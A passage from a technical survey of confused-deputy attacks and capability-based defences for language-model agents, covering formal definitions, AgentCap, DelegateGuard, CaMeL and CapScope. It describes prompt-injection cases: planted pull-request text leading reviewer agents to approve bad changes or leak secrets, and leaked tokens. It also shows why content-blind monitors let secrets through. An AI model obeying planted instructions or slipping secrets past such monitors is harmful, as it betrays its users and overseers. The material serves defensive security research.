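| E. Composability of authorities | A resource can itself hold and use authority | Not specified | Yes |
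| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | A program can pass authority only to programs it already has access to | Not specified | Yes |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | The system can control access to resources that appear while it is running | Yes | Yes |

Giving each program only the authority its task needs requires properties B and G. An access list usually names an account, so every program running under that account gets the same access. With property B, an operator could give each review run its own authority.

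Properties A and D matter most for confused deputies. Tymshare's compiler lacked D, so it couldn't limit each permission to its proper purpose. Separate capabilities would have let it do so, but they protect a program only if it uses them carefully. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still become a confused deputy. An agent holding several tokens could make the same mistake.

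Property A removes the need for this care, since the customer can't refer to the billing file. Property A also implies D, because every request for a resource must include the capability for it. Miller and colleagues sum up the prospects of avoiding confused deputies as "hopeless without D, best if A".

They write that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, and that removing ambient authority helps but doesn't guarantee safety. Property A rules out one common kind of attack, in which someone names a resource they have no right to use.

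### Passing authority on and taking it back

According to Habitat Chronicles, a program in an object-capability system can obtain a capability in only three ways. It can create the resource, receive the capability from a program that already has it, or start out with it. An operator could therefore determine what a reviewer agent could do by checking what the workflow gave it at the start, what other programs could pass to it, and what it could create. A file name or pull request number in a stranger's text would not give the agent any new capability.

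Suppose a workflow has a capability to post a review on a pull request and is designed to delegate it to the agent that writes the review. The workflow also needs a capability to the agent, which lets it send the agent a message containing the posting capability. The agent can't take the posting capability for itself, and no outsider can make the transfer happen.

The workflow can give the agent a weaker capability than its own, which is called attenuation. To do this, it creates a small object that holds the full capability but accepts only some requests, and gives the agent a capability to that object. Habitat Chronicles gives the examples of read-only access to a file and access to a single folder. A similar object could allow access only at certain times or only once. Programmers can combine these limits, such as by turning access to a whole file system into read-only access to one file.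 *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states the rule that the holder of a capability can derive a weaker one for somebody else but never a stronger one. A reviewer agent might get only the ability to read one pull request and post one review on it.

A program can grant access through a capability and later revoke that access, even though nobody else can remove a capability from the program that holds it. Miller and colleagues make this point in reply to critics who argued that capabilities can't be withdrawn. They use a method that Redell described in 1974, which relies on a pair of linked objects called forwarders. The workflow would give the agent a capability to the first forwarder and keep control of the second. The agent's messages would pass through both to reach the review. When the run ended, the workflow would make the second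 forwarder stop passing messages. The agent would still hold its capability but could no longer use it to reach the review. Any program the agent had passed the capability to would lose access too.

Property F also makes confinement possible, which means keeping authority within a chosen group of programs. If no capability leads out of the group, no program in it can pass authority to the outside. In 1984 Boebert argued that capability systems could not enforce a related rule, which stops secret information from flowing to a lower security level. In Boebert's example, a low-security program has a capability to write to a low-security area of memory, and stores the capability there. A high-security program reads the area, obtains the capability and can then use it to copy secrets into that area.

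Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's argument holds only if programs can send a capability anywhere they can send data. Most capability systems distinguish capabilities from data, so a program that can exchange only data with another can't pass it a capability. Miller and colleagues accept the argument for systems that can't make this distinction.

GitHub's tokens have this weakness because a token is a string of characters. An agent that can post a comment can post its token in the comment, as happened in Comment and Control, and whoever reads it can use it until it expires. Narrowing a token's permissions therefore limits what its holder can do (attenuation) but doesn't stop the agent from passing it to others (confinement).

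### A definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks

Miller and colleagues argued in words and diagrams. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) tested such claims mathematically by designing a very small programming language and running it under different security rules.

Every memory location *r* in this language has an owner, O(*r*), and the owners are ranked by how trusted they are. Each part of a program runs with a maximum level of authority, ρ, and may write to *r* only if ρ ≥ O(*r*). The language checks this when code tries to write under the access-control rules, but when code obtains a reference for writing under the capability rules. The earlier check enforces property A, since no code can hold a writing reference that it isn't allowed to use.

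The program also has a slot for an attacker's code, which runs with authority ρA. E[*c*] stands for the whole program with attacker code *c* in the slot, H for the contents of memory at the start, and AIS for the set of locations the attacker would like to change. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every *c* with which it runs to completion, every location *r* in AIS meets at least one of two conditions:

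1. No adversary control: *r* ends up with the same contents whatever code the attacker puts in the slot.
2. Direct adversary write: the attacker could have given *r* those contents by running code alone, without the rest of the program.

In symbols, where →* means "runs until it reaches" and "final" marks a finished program, the definition is:

∀*c*, H′ such that ⟨H, E[*c*]⟩ →* ⟨H′, final⟩, and ∀*r* ∈ AIS:

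(∀*c*′, H″: ⟨H, E[*c*′]⟩ →* ⟨H″, final⟩ ⇒ H′(*r*) = H″(*r*)) or (∃*c*″, H‴: ⟨H, ρA{*c*″}⟩ →* ⟨H‴, final⟩ and H′(*r*) = H‴(*r*))

The first condition covers locations where there is no attack, and the second covers locations where the attacker has no need of a deputy.

Rajani and colleagues then write Hardy's compiler in this language. The customer, who is the attacker, fills one location with a program to compile and another with a reference to the place where the output should go. The compiler runs with the highest authority, compiles the program and writes the result to that place.

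Under the access-control rules, the customer can supply a reference to a protected location, and the compiler overwrites that location. Both conditions fail because compiling a different program would have left different contents there, and the customer could not have written to the location without the compiler. Under the capability rules, the customer's code stops as soon as it tries to obtain the reference. It can supply only destinations it could have written to anyway, so the second condition always holds, which proves that Hardy's remedy works against this attack.

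### Three attacks that capabilities allow

Rajani and colleagues give three more examples in which the deputy already holds the reference to the protected location, so the attacker doesn't have to supply it.

In the value attack, the attacker can write to one location but not to a second, and the deputy copies the contents of the first into the second. Whether the attacker writes 41 or 42 in the first location, the same number ends up in the second. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, with the web server as the deputy. Cline's release job was exposed to a similar attack because it loaded cached files that an outsider could replace.

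In the second example, the attacker influences a branch, a point where a program does one of two things depending on a condition. The deputy runs this command, where *a* is a location that the attacker can write to and *h* is a protected one:

if *a* is true, then *h* := 41, else *h* := 42

The attacker can only set *a* to true or false. The deputy's programmer chose the protected location and both numbers, but the attacker decides which number the deputy writes. The first condition fails because changing *a* changes *h*, and the second fails because the attacker can't write to *h* directly.

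The third example relies on a reference to a protected location, left in memory before the attack. The deputy picks up this reference and uses it to write a value to the protected location. It takes that value from another location, whose contents the attacker can change. The capability rules prevent the attacker from reading the stored reference, but they don't prevent the deputy from using it to write the attacker's value.

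The compiler attack depends on explicit designation, in which the attacker gives the deputy the reference. Rajani and colleagues call the other three cases implicit designation, because the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences how it is used. The table shows which rules are certain to stop each attack. The last two columns cover provenance tracking, in which the language records whose data influenced each value.

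| Attack | Access control | Capabilities | Provenance of values only | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the reference (compiler) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker controls the value | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker influences a branch | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deputy uses a stored reference | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Rajani and colleagues present this as a correction to earlier work, and say that a diagram by Miller and colleagues seems to suggest that property A makes confused deputy attacks impossible. The text around the diagram, however, limits the claim to attackers who name a resource they shouldn't reach. Miller and colleagues could reasonably regard the other three deputies as badly written programs, but giving such a deputy its authority as a capability still does not make it safe.

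### When capabilities are enough

Rajani and colleagues also prove that under two conditions, capabilities do stop every confused deputy attack in their language. Call a location protected if the attacker wants to change it and isn't allowed to write to it. The first condition is that memory contains no reference for writing to a protected location when the program starts. The second is that no deputy has such a reference in its code. This is their Theorem 4:

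nihrH(H, ρA) and nihrP(E) ⇒ CDAF-E(E, H, →C)

The two terms on the left are the conditions on memory and code. The term on the right means the program is free from confused deputy attacks under the capability rules, apart from exceptions the programmer has declared.

In the proof, a deputy can get a reference to a protected location only from its own code, from memory or from the attacker. The two conditions exclude the first two sources, and the capability rules exclude the third. A deputy therefore never obtains such a reference, so it never writes to a protected location.

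The restrictions prevent the deputy from doing any work that involves a protected location. Rajani and colleagues say that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. If approving a change counts as writing to a protected location, a reviewer agent meets the conditions only if it cannot approve changes.

The declared exceptions make the definition more practical. In the paper's version of the compiler example, the compiler also records how much each customer owes. This amount depends on the program the customer submitted, so the customer influences a protected billing file, as intended. The programmer can mark the billing command as endorsed, which excludes it from the definition's test. The test covers only unbroken stretches of the program that contain no endorsed command. The compiler still fails because the command that writes the output is not endorsed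 and remains open to attack.

Endorsement records that somebody meant to allow the influence. The billing calculation may still be wrong, or a customer may still be able to manipulate it.

### Why full provenance tracking succeeds

Full provenance tracking has none of these requirements for the deputy's code or for memory. It starts from the access-control rules and adds a trust label to every value. If the program reads several locations to compute a value, the value's label can be no higher than that of the least trusted owner of those locations.

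The language also keeps a label for the program's current position, called *pc* after "program counter". When the program enters a branch, *pc* drops to the level of the condition's label if that is lower, and it returns to its old level when the branch ends. Before code that isn't endorsed can write to a location *r*, it must pass this test, as well as the usual check on its authority:

ℓr ⊓ ℓv ⊓ pc ≥ O(*r*)

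Here ℓr is the label of the reference, ℓv is the label of the value, and ⊓ gives the highest label that is at or below every label it combines.

In the branch example, the condition comes from a location with the attacker's low trust level. When the deputy enters the branch, *pc* drops to that level. Writing either 41 or 42 to *h* then requires that level to be at least as high as the level of *h*'s owner, which it isn't, so the program stops. Tracking values alone would miss this attack, because both numbers are constants from the deputy's own code and carry the highest label.

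Rajani and colleagues prove that full provenance tracking stops every confused deputy attack in their language, whatever the deputy's code and memory contain, again excluding endorsed commands. They do this by proving a strictly stronger property called non-interference, which requires that the attacker can't affect any protected part of memory, either through code or through the data initially in memory.

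Full provenance tracking protects the branch by stopping the program before it writes anything. The definition considers only runs that finish, so a program that stops early counts as safe. Full provenance tracking also stops some harmless programs. Rajani and colleagues give five examples with no confused deputy attack, and it stops two of them, including one that has the same branch as before but no attacker.

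*Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding that capabilities can't prevent all confused deputy attacks, and it also tracks both data and branches. Its language is closer to real systems, because programs can pass functions to each other and the attacker's code can ignore the language's rules. In the paper's example, a currency exchange asks each customer for a function for collecting payment. An attacker supplies the exchange's own function for paying customers, so the exchange pays out when it should be collecting. To prevent this, the exchange treats any call through a customer's function as untrusted, and its payment function refuses untrusted calls. Ren, Chen and colleagues proved that programs following their rules are free from such attacks, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof covers only code that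 passes their checks in advance, and nobody has a way to run such checks on a language model's judgement.

### The branch example as a code review

Rajani and colleagues wrote about small programs, not code review, so applying their branch example to a reviewer agent is an interpretation and not one of their theorems. The location *a* becomes the text of the pull request and *h* becomes the status of the agent's review. The model's judgement is the condition:

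if the model judges the change safe, then status := approve, else status := reject

Suppose the operator has followed capability principles. The agent's only capability lets it set the status of one review to either "approve" or "reject". A stranger can't substitute another pull request, add another value or supply a new capability. But the stranger wrote the text the agent reads, and a different text could have produced a different verdict, so the first condition fails. GitHub doesn't let the stranger set the status directly, so the second condition fails too. By this definition, the agent is open to a confused deputy attack even though every restriction on it works.

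But the definition is broader than an operator would want. An author who fixes a bug and earns approval has also influenced the status. Even a reviewer that never made mistakes would fail the test, so failing it doesn't show that an agent is easy to mislead. An operator wants the verdict to depend on the quality of the code, not on planted instructions. A capability can't distinguish between these influences, because the agent uses the same authority in the same way in both cases. A provenance label can't either, because the code and the instructions come from the same author.

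Full provenance tracking would prevent corrupted verdicts, but only by blocking all verdicts. A model's answer can depend on everything in its prompt, so it would carry the label of the least trusted text there. The language would then block the model from writing "reject" as well as "approve". An operator could mark the review as endorsed so that it could run, but the proof would no longer cover the verdict.

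Ren and colleagues consider functions that untrusted code can call and that change trusted data to be dangerous but indispensable. They point out that ordinary applications have to influence an operating system's protected data through system calls. Automated review of strangers' code likewise has to let untrusted text affect a trusted result.

### What counts as a confused deputy

Other researchers define the problem in a way that leaves planted text out. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), Siu, He and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the person giving the agent its task asks for something they aren't allowed to have. The system knows who this person is, and the agent has the permission that the person lacks. In their example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up using its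 own access. If R is the set of permitted accesses, the definition is:

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

Siu and colleagues classify planted text as indirect prompt injection, which requires an instruction from a source the system has not authenticated and a resulting action that doesn't serve the user's task.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions about the Azure DevOps flaw, in which hidden text led an agent to approve a pull request and copy a confidential page. Siu and colleagues would not call the agent a confused deputy, because the developer who requested the review was allowed to do both. The approval would make it one under Rajani and colleagues' definition, because someone without the right to approve determined the outcome. Their definition doesn't cover the copied page in the same way, since it concerns unauthorised writing, not unauthorised reading.

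Several other definitions include planted text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes an agent with legitimate authority that an attacker manipulates through injected content, so that "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended". David C applies the term to any system that an attacker can coerce into acting for the attacker's benefit. This typically, but not always, involves extra privileges. His definition would include a recruitment tool that approves a CV because of a hidden line, even if the tool can only give an opinion.

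Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines a confused deputy by four facts: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. This definition covers the Azure DevOps case only if a pull request's description counts as a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* would count it as one, because it treats planted text as an attacker's request that arrives inside a document instead of through an explicit call.

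The choice of definition determines what a developer has to do before claiming to have solved the problem. If a confused deputy is an agent that exceeds its user's permissions, the developer can solve the problem by making the agent act with those permissions. The agent in the Azure DevOps demonstration already acted with its user's permissions, and the attack still succeeded.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* limits an agent to the authority shared by everyone in the chain that delegated the task to it, and concludes that this rules out confused deputies by design. A stranger who opens a pull request isn't part of that chain, so the stranger's lack of authority doesn't reduce what the agent may do. If the maintainers and the workflow can all approve changes, so can the agent, and text planted in the pull request can still lead it to approve a bad one. Including the stranger in the chain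 would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't approve anything.

In a later paper, Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, makes this choice explicit. Gallo's basic rule is that an action can't use more authority than any of the events that directly caused it:

C(*e*) ⊆ C(*p*) for every direct cause *p* of *e*

Here C is the authority that an event carries. If a maintainer's request and a stranger's text both count as causes of a verdict, the agent may use only the authority that both carry, which does not include approving the change. An operator can authorise an exception, but Gallo's proof doesn't cover actions that depend on one. The proof also assumes that the system has recorded every relevant cause.

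Gallo keeps authority separate from influence. Gallo's rule allows an action if every cause of it already carries the necessary authority, even when untrusted data has affected the action, while non-interference could still forbid it. A system could therefore satisfy Gallo's rule and remain open to an attack that full provenance tracking would stop.

Siu and colleagues' framework covers corrupted verdicts, but catching them requires a different kind of check. In the framework, an action is secure only if it serves the user's task, as judged by an ideal function that is always right. They acknowledge that real systems can only approximate this function, for instance by asking another model. Approving a dangerous change doesn't serve the task of reviewing it, so the function would have to recognise that the change is dangerous. A second model standing in for the function would have to review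 the code too, and the stranger's text could also mislead that model.

Their formula also has a redundant check on the source of an instruction. The check accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's task, but another part of the formula already requires every action to serve that task. In one of their own examples, a shopping agent reads an instruction on a recipe website about which of the user's payment cards to use. They call following it a security violation, but the check would allow it because the purchase serves the user's task.

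## Capability systems built for language-model agents

Several recent systems apply capability ideas to language-model agents. AgentCap issues a token for each tool call, DelegateGuard limits the authority that one agent can pass to another, and CaMeL labels the data that an agent handles. The word "capability" means something different in each. In all three, someone has to decide how much authority a task needs before the software can enforce that decision.

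### AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that stands between an agent and its tools. To use a tool, the agent submits the call it wants to make and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill. A policy engine, which contains no language model, then checks seven conditions in this order:

1. AgentCap has not suspended the agent.
2. The operator's catalogue includes the tool.
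3. Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have a trusted source.
4. The policy permits the declared purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a token for each step that must come first, such as checking the balance before a payment.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

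If every condition holds, the engine issues a signed token that names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. Under the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. A separate gateway checks the token just before the tool runs, including whether the right agent presented it. A stranger who read such a token in a public comment could not simply use it the way they could use a GitHub token.

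For the third condition, AgentCap records which values came from trusted material, such as the user's request, and which came from untrusted material, such as a retrieved document. It refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted material. ScopeGate also checks recipients, but against a list that the operator fixes in advance.

An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session under an attenuation rule. If τ is the original token and τ′ the one passed on, then:

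τ′ ⊑ τ when a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further times the holder may pass the token on. Because d falls with each delegation, every chain of delegation ends. The gateway verifies each link back to the original token. The action and the resource must stay the same, so an agent that may write to a folder can't use this rule to give another agent read-only access, or access to a single file. The object-capability systems in the previous section allow both.

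By default, AgentCap's trust score starts at 0.8, loses 30% of its value with each refused call, and regains 1% of the remaining distance to 1 with each normal outcome. The banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment, so one refusal, which lowers the score to 0.56, blocks all payments until the agent has had 79 normal outcomes. A third refusal in a row lowers the score to 0.274, and AgentCap suspends the agent. A stranger whose pull request provoked three refused calls could therefore shut down a code reviewer that used these settings.

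A person writes AgentCap's policy and the model can't change it, but the model chooses which purpose to declare. If a user asks only for a summary of recent transactions, a misled agent can still declare that it is paying a bill, because the banking policy permits that purpose. AgentCap then relies on its other checks, mainly the one on the recipient, to stop the payment. Its tokens are narrow, but the policy for issuing them covers a whole area of work rather than one user's task.

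### How well AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two simulated benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 attack cases that combine those tasks with planted instructions. InjecAgent has 1,054 attack cases, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao added 51 ordinary ones. They ran every case with and without AgentCap on two OpenAI models.

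| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | With AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, unprotected | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

The share of users' tasks completed under attack fell by at most 4.18 percentage points. Without an attack, the drop was larger in one case, where GPT-5.4's completion rate on AgentDojo fell by 7.2 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

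The two zeros are partly due to GPT-5.4 itself. With GPT-4o, some attacks succeeded because the policy did not mark an argument as sensitive or a source as untrusted. GPT-5.4 ran under the same kind of policy, but no attack succeeded through such omissions. Other attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something, which AgentCap does not try to prevent. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports 20 such cases in AgentDojo, so GPT-5.4 must have resisted those without AgentCap's help.

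The tests also favoured AgentCap in two ways. First, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies after reading the benchmark's ordinary tasks, although they froze the policies before running any attacks. An operator usually knows less about what users will ask for. Second, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested only fixed attacks and left adaptive ones to future work. An adaptive attacker could look for arguments and sources that the policy's author forgot.

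### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, are concerned with agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. Their system keeps a table of capabilities outside the models. Each entry records:

- who holds the capability, and for what purpose
- which kinds of data the holder may handle
- which operations it may perform
- where it may send data
- how many more times it may delegate
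- whether anyone has revoked the capability.

An agent's request must stay within all of these limits. Revoking a capability also disables every capability derived from it, so a helper that resumes after the user cancels a task can no longer act.

If an agent with capability P creates capability C for a helper, DelegateGuard requires:

purpose(C) ≼ purpose(P), labels(C) ⊆ labels(P), operations(C) ⊆ operations(P), destinations(C) ⊆ destinations(P) and depth(C) < depth(P)

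The sign ≼ means the helper's purpose is the same as the agent's or a part of it. Unlike AgentCap's rule, this one lets an agent pass on fewer operations than it has. For example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract can give a helper only what it needs to format the text and return it to the user. If the contract contains a planted instruction to send it to an outside server, DelegateGuard stops the helper from doing so because that server is not among the helper's destinations.

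A trusted program called an adapter decides what the first agent in the chain may do. In the prototype it uses a template for each type of task, and in a real deployment it could also use company rules and the user's confirmation. The models can't influence this first grant, and they can request delegation only within its limits.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard in five simulated office workflows, one of them a code review. In the first test, it blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 ordinary actions. They point out that any correct implementation would do this, because each attack broke one of the rules. Two small open models, given the same planted instructions, tried to carry out 42 and 44 of the 45 attacks.

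Another test used longer conversations, in which agents running on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. The 45 attacked runs covered five workflows, with nine runs each. Without protection, 38 of the 45 leaked data. With DelegateGuard, only the nine code-review runs did.

### Why the code reviews leaked

In the simulated code review, the agent handles details of an unannounced vulnerability and must post a review comment that outsiders can read. Planted text leads it to include those details in the comment. DelegateGuard allows the comment because the agent is the capability's authorized holder, is using it for the authorized purpose and is posting to a permitted place.

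Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this doesn't depend on how they built DelegateGuard. Their Proposition 1 applies to any monitor whose decisions depend on the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of delegation, but not on a message's content or length. If such a monitor lets an agent send messages somewhere an outsider can observe, the agent can send any secret there.

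The proof compares two messages. Suppose the monitor permits the first, an ordinary message from holder h, for purpose p, using operation o, with data labels L, to destination s. The second message has the same h, p, o, L and s, but its text is the secret. The monitor ignores the text, so it must permit the second message too, and the outsider reads the secret at s.

The proof depends on the secret reaching the monitor with the same labels as the ordinary message. A monitor could stop the leak if trusted software labelled the secret differently and the agent could not remove the label. In DelegateGuard's design, the software that fetches the data labels it, but in the adaptive tests the agent declared its own labels and could leave one out. Even with reliable labels, a reviewer that has to discuss a secret in public would need permission to send data with that label.

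Withholding secrets from the agent prevents leaks more reliably. Limiting the form of the output would also help. A reviewer that could answer only "approve" or "reject" could leak at most one bit per review.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences on 26 attacks, most of them designed to stay within the agent's authority.

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Ordinary actions blocked, of 5 |
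|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Allowlist of destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules about which labelled data may go where | 3 | 0 |
| Filter that looks for the secret in outgoing text | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better than the allowlist here. In ten further cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted place. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the allowlist permitted them. A project with one reviewer agent and no helpers would therefore gain less from DelegateGuard than a company with long chains of agents.

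### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the work without reading any untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL's parts fit together using an example in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

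1. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The program asks the quarantined model to find the address in it.
4. The interpreter labels the answer with its source, because the address came from an email that a stranger may have written.
5. Before the program sends the reminder, a policy checks the label. If it doesn't trust the address, it can refuse or ask the user.

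Step 4 fixes a weakness in Willison's original proposal. There, a planted instruction could not make the quarantined model call a tool, but it could make that model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model's plan would then send the message to that address. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, explains that the attacker can still change the address in CaMeL. However, CaMeL's policy checks where the address came from before the program can use it.

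CaMeL's "capabilities" are these labels, which record where a value came from and who may read it. They are not object capabilities. A labelled address does not let a program send email. The program calls the email tool by name, and the label is only an input to the policy check on that call. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) draw the same distinction between CaMeL's labels and their own capabilities, which are permissions to use a particular tool with particular arguments. CaMeL is closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied than to the capabilities they compared it with.

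Karp (2025) told a mailing list about CaMeL in *Capabilities and prompt injection*. Mark Miller, an object-capability researcher who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, replied that CaMeL's capabilities "don't even sound vaguely like ocaps" (object capabilities). He thought they sounded like taint tracking, which marks data from untrusted sources, and that this could be very valuable against prompt injection.

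Miller doubted that CaMeL could offer hard guarantees, however. A model that makes mistakes could, with some small probability, write any program that a malicious programmer might write. Protecting against all such programs would require full information-flow tracking, which would also reject a lot of correct code. Miller was responding to a description of CaMeL, not to a test of it, and called the response a "brief cursory reaction".

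*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) supports part of the objection. It identifies a gap in how CaMeL tracks branches. A program might label a customer rich by default and change the label only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL does not record that the label depends on the secret balance, and a later step can reveal that the balance is high. The paper identifies a second gap, outside the interpreter, in the loop that retries a failed program. Whether CaMeL blocked an attempt reveals one bit about the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

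An outsider would find these gaps hard to exploit if the privileged model never reads untrusted text, because that model writes the program. The gaps matter more if the model makes a mistake, which was Miller's concern. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved in Lean that its tracking is sound, apart from exceptions that a programmer has to declare. An agent running on it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

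### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL blocks attacks well. Xu and colleagues ran it on 15 open-weight models, and only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on the same small model. But CaMeL makes agents slower and more expensive to run, and they finish fewer tasks.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced CaMeL, reported good results on AgentDojo, but Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo suits CaMeL unusually well. An agent can fully plan most AgentDojo tasks before reading any data, and only six of the 97 require it to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes, including 20 about managing GitHub repositories. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in their main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks.

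Other researchers measured time and tokens while testing their own defences. The table includes results from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and *AttriGuard* (2026).

| Source | Measure | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injections* | Tokens for the median AgentDojo task, GPT-4o | 1 | 2.82 times the input, 2.73 times the output |
| *AttriGuard* | Running time, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.48 seconds | 165.47 seconds |
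| Li and colleagues, *ToolFence* | Running time on a subset of tasks | 1 | 12.95 times |
| Xu and colleagues | Tokens per task, 15 open-weight models | 28,000 | 93,700 |
| Xu and colleagues | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Li and colleagues, *AgentDyn* | Open-ended tasks completed, no attack, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% |

An operator with a large commercial model would probably see better figures than Xu and colleagues report. Thirteen of their 15 models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and small models often failed to write a working program. Granite-4.2-8B failed to do so in 68% of runs. After a failure, CaMeL returns the error to the model for repair, up to ten times, which uses more tokens.

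Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. Developers also have to document their tools more fully. The privileged model writes code to handle a tool's output before the tool has returned any, so the documentation has to describe the form the output will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes this as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

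A simple code review might fit CaMeL. The plan could be to fetch the diff, have the quarantined model assess it, and post the result. A reviewer that decides which files to open after seeing the diff would fit less well, because its choice would depend on untrusted text.

### Who decides what a task needs

CaMeL's developers say that users have to write and maintain security policies. They also warn of "user fatigue", in which people who get too many approval requests start accepting them all. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on more AI, but he is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires end users to think about security policies.

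Even specialists make mistakes in these policies. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before use. In a customer-service example, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer because two rules contradicted each other. Tran-Truong and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the grants made by DelegateGuard's adapter. When they added one outside destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, though the monitor worked exactly as before. Some other errors blocked all ordinary actions.

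A model could write the policy instead, but it may write a bad one. Xu and colleagues tested three systems in which the agent's own model writes the rules that limit it, using 15 different models. Progent let attacks through on 14 of the models, and the other two systems on 13 and 11. Progent's policies also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents tried to make under attack. Larger models did not write safer policies. Among the Qwen3 models, the success rate of attacks under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models were better at following planted instructions.

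Xu and colleagues' system, CapLite, avoids such policies. Fixed rules classify each tool from its description, and the agent commits to a list of changes before it reads any untrusted text. The agent can then use only recipients, amounts and other targets that the user stated in the request or confirms. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% without protection. CapLite does not restrict the text of a message, and Xu and colleagues' count excludes the 20 attacks that request only a sentence.

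*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a permission system for coding agents. A model proposes the permissions for a task after seeing only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary software turns the proposal into an upper limit that can't be raised during the task without the user's approval. Each helper agent then receives only some of those permissions. The agent that runs the tests, for example, can't edit the source code, so a planted instruction in the test output can't make it add a back door.

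Across 300 runs on five small repair tasks, planted instructions took effect in 47 of the 75 runs with no restrictions, 33 of the 75 in which all the agents shared one policy written for the task, and three of the 75 with CapScope. In those three, the planted text came through the instruction file AGENTS.md. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope, compared with 72 without restrictions, and the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145.

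CapScope would face an extra difficulty with pull requests, because a stranger chooses the names of any new files and the model that proposes permissions would read them. Bouras and colleagues did not test attacks through file names.

A policy for a whole task can also leave an agent with access it no longer needs. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that gives a coding agent temporary handles to particular files and withdraws them when the relevant part of the task ends. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to use a handle after that point, while a version that did not withdraw handles allowed all ten. Someone still has to write a contract for each task, listing the extra files the agent may request.

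AgentCap, DelegateGuard and CapScope all let a model name any resource, then check whether the agent may use it. This is why Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope is not an object-capability system. The distinction matters to Karp, who gives this definition in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a discussion started by Miller (2026): "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Karp objects to treating the problem as a bug in the deputy to be fixed by checking its input, and says that limiting a program's privileges solves other problems, but not this one.

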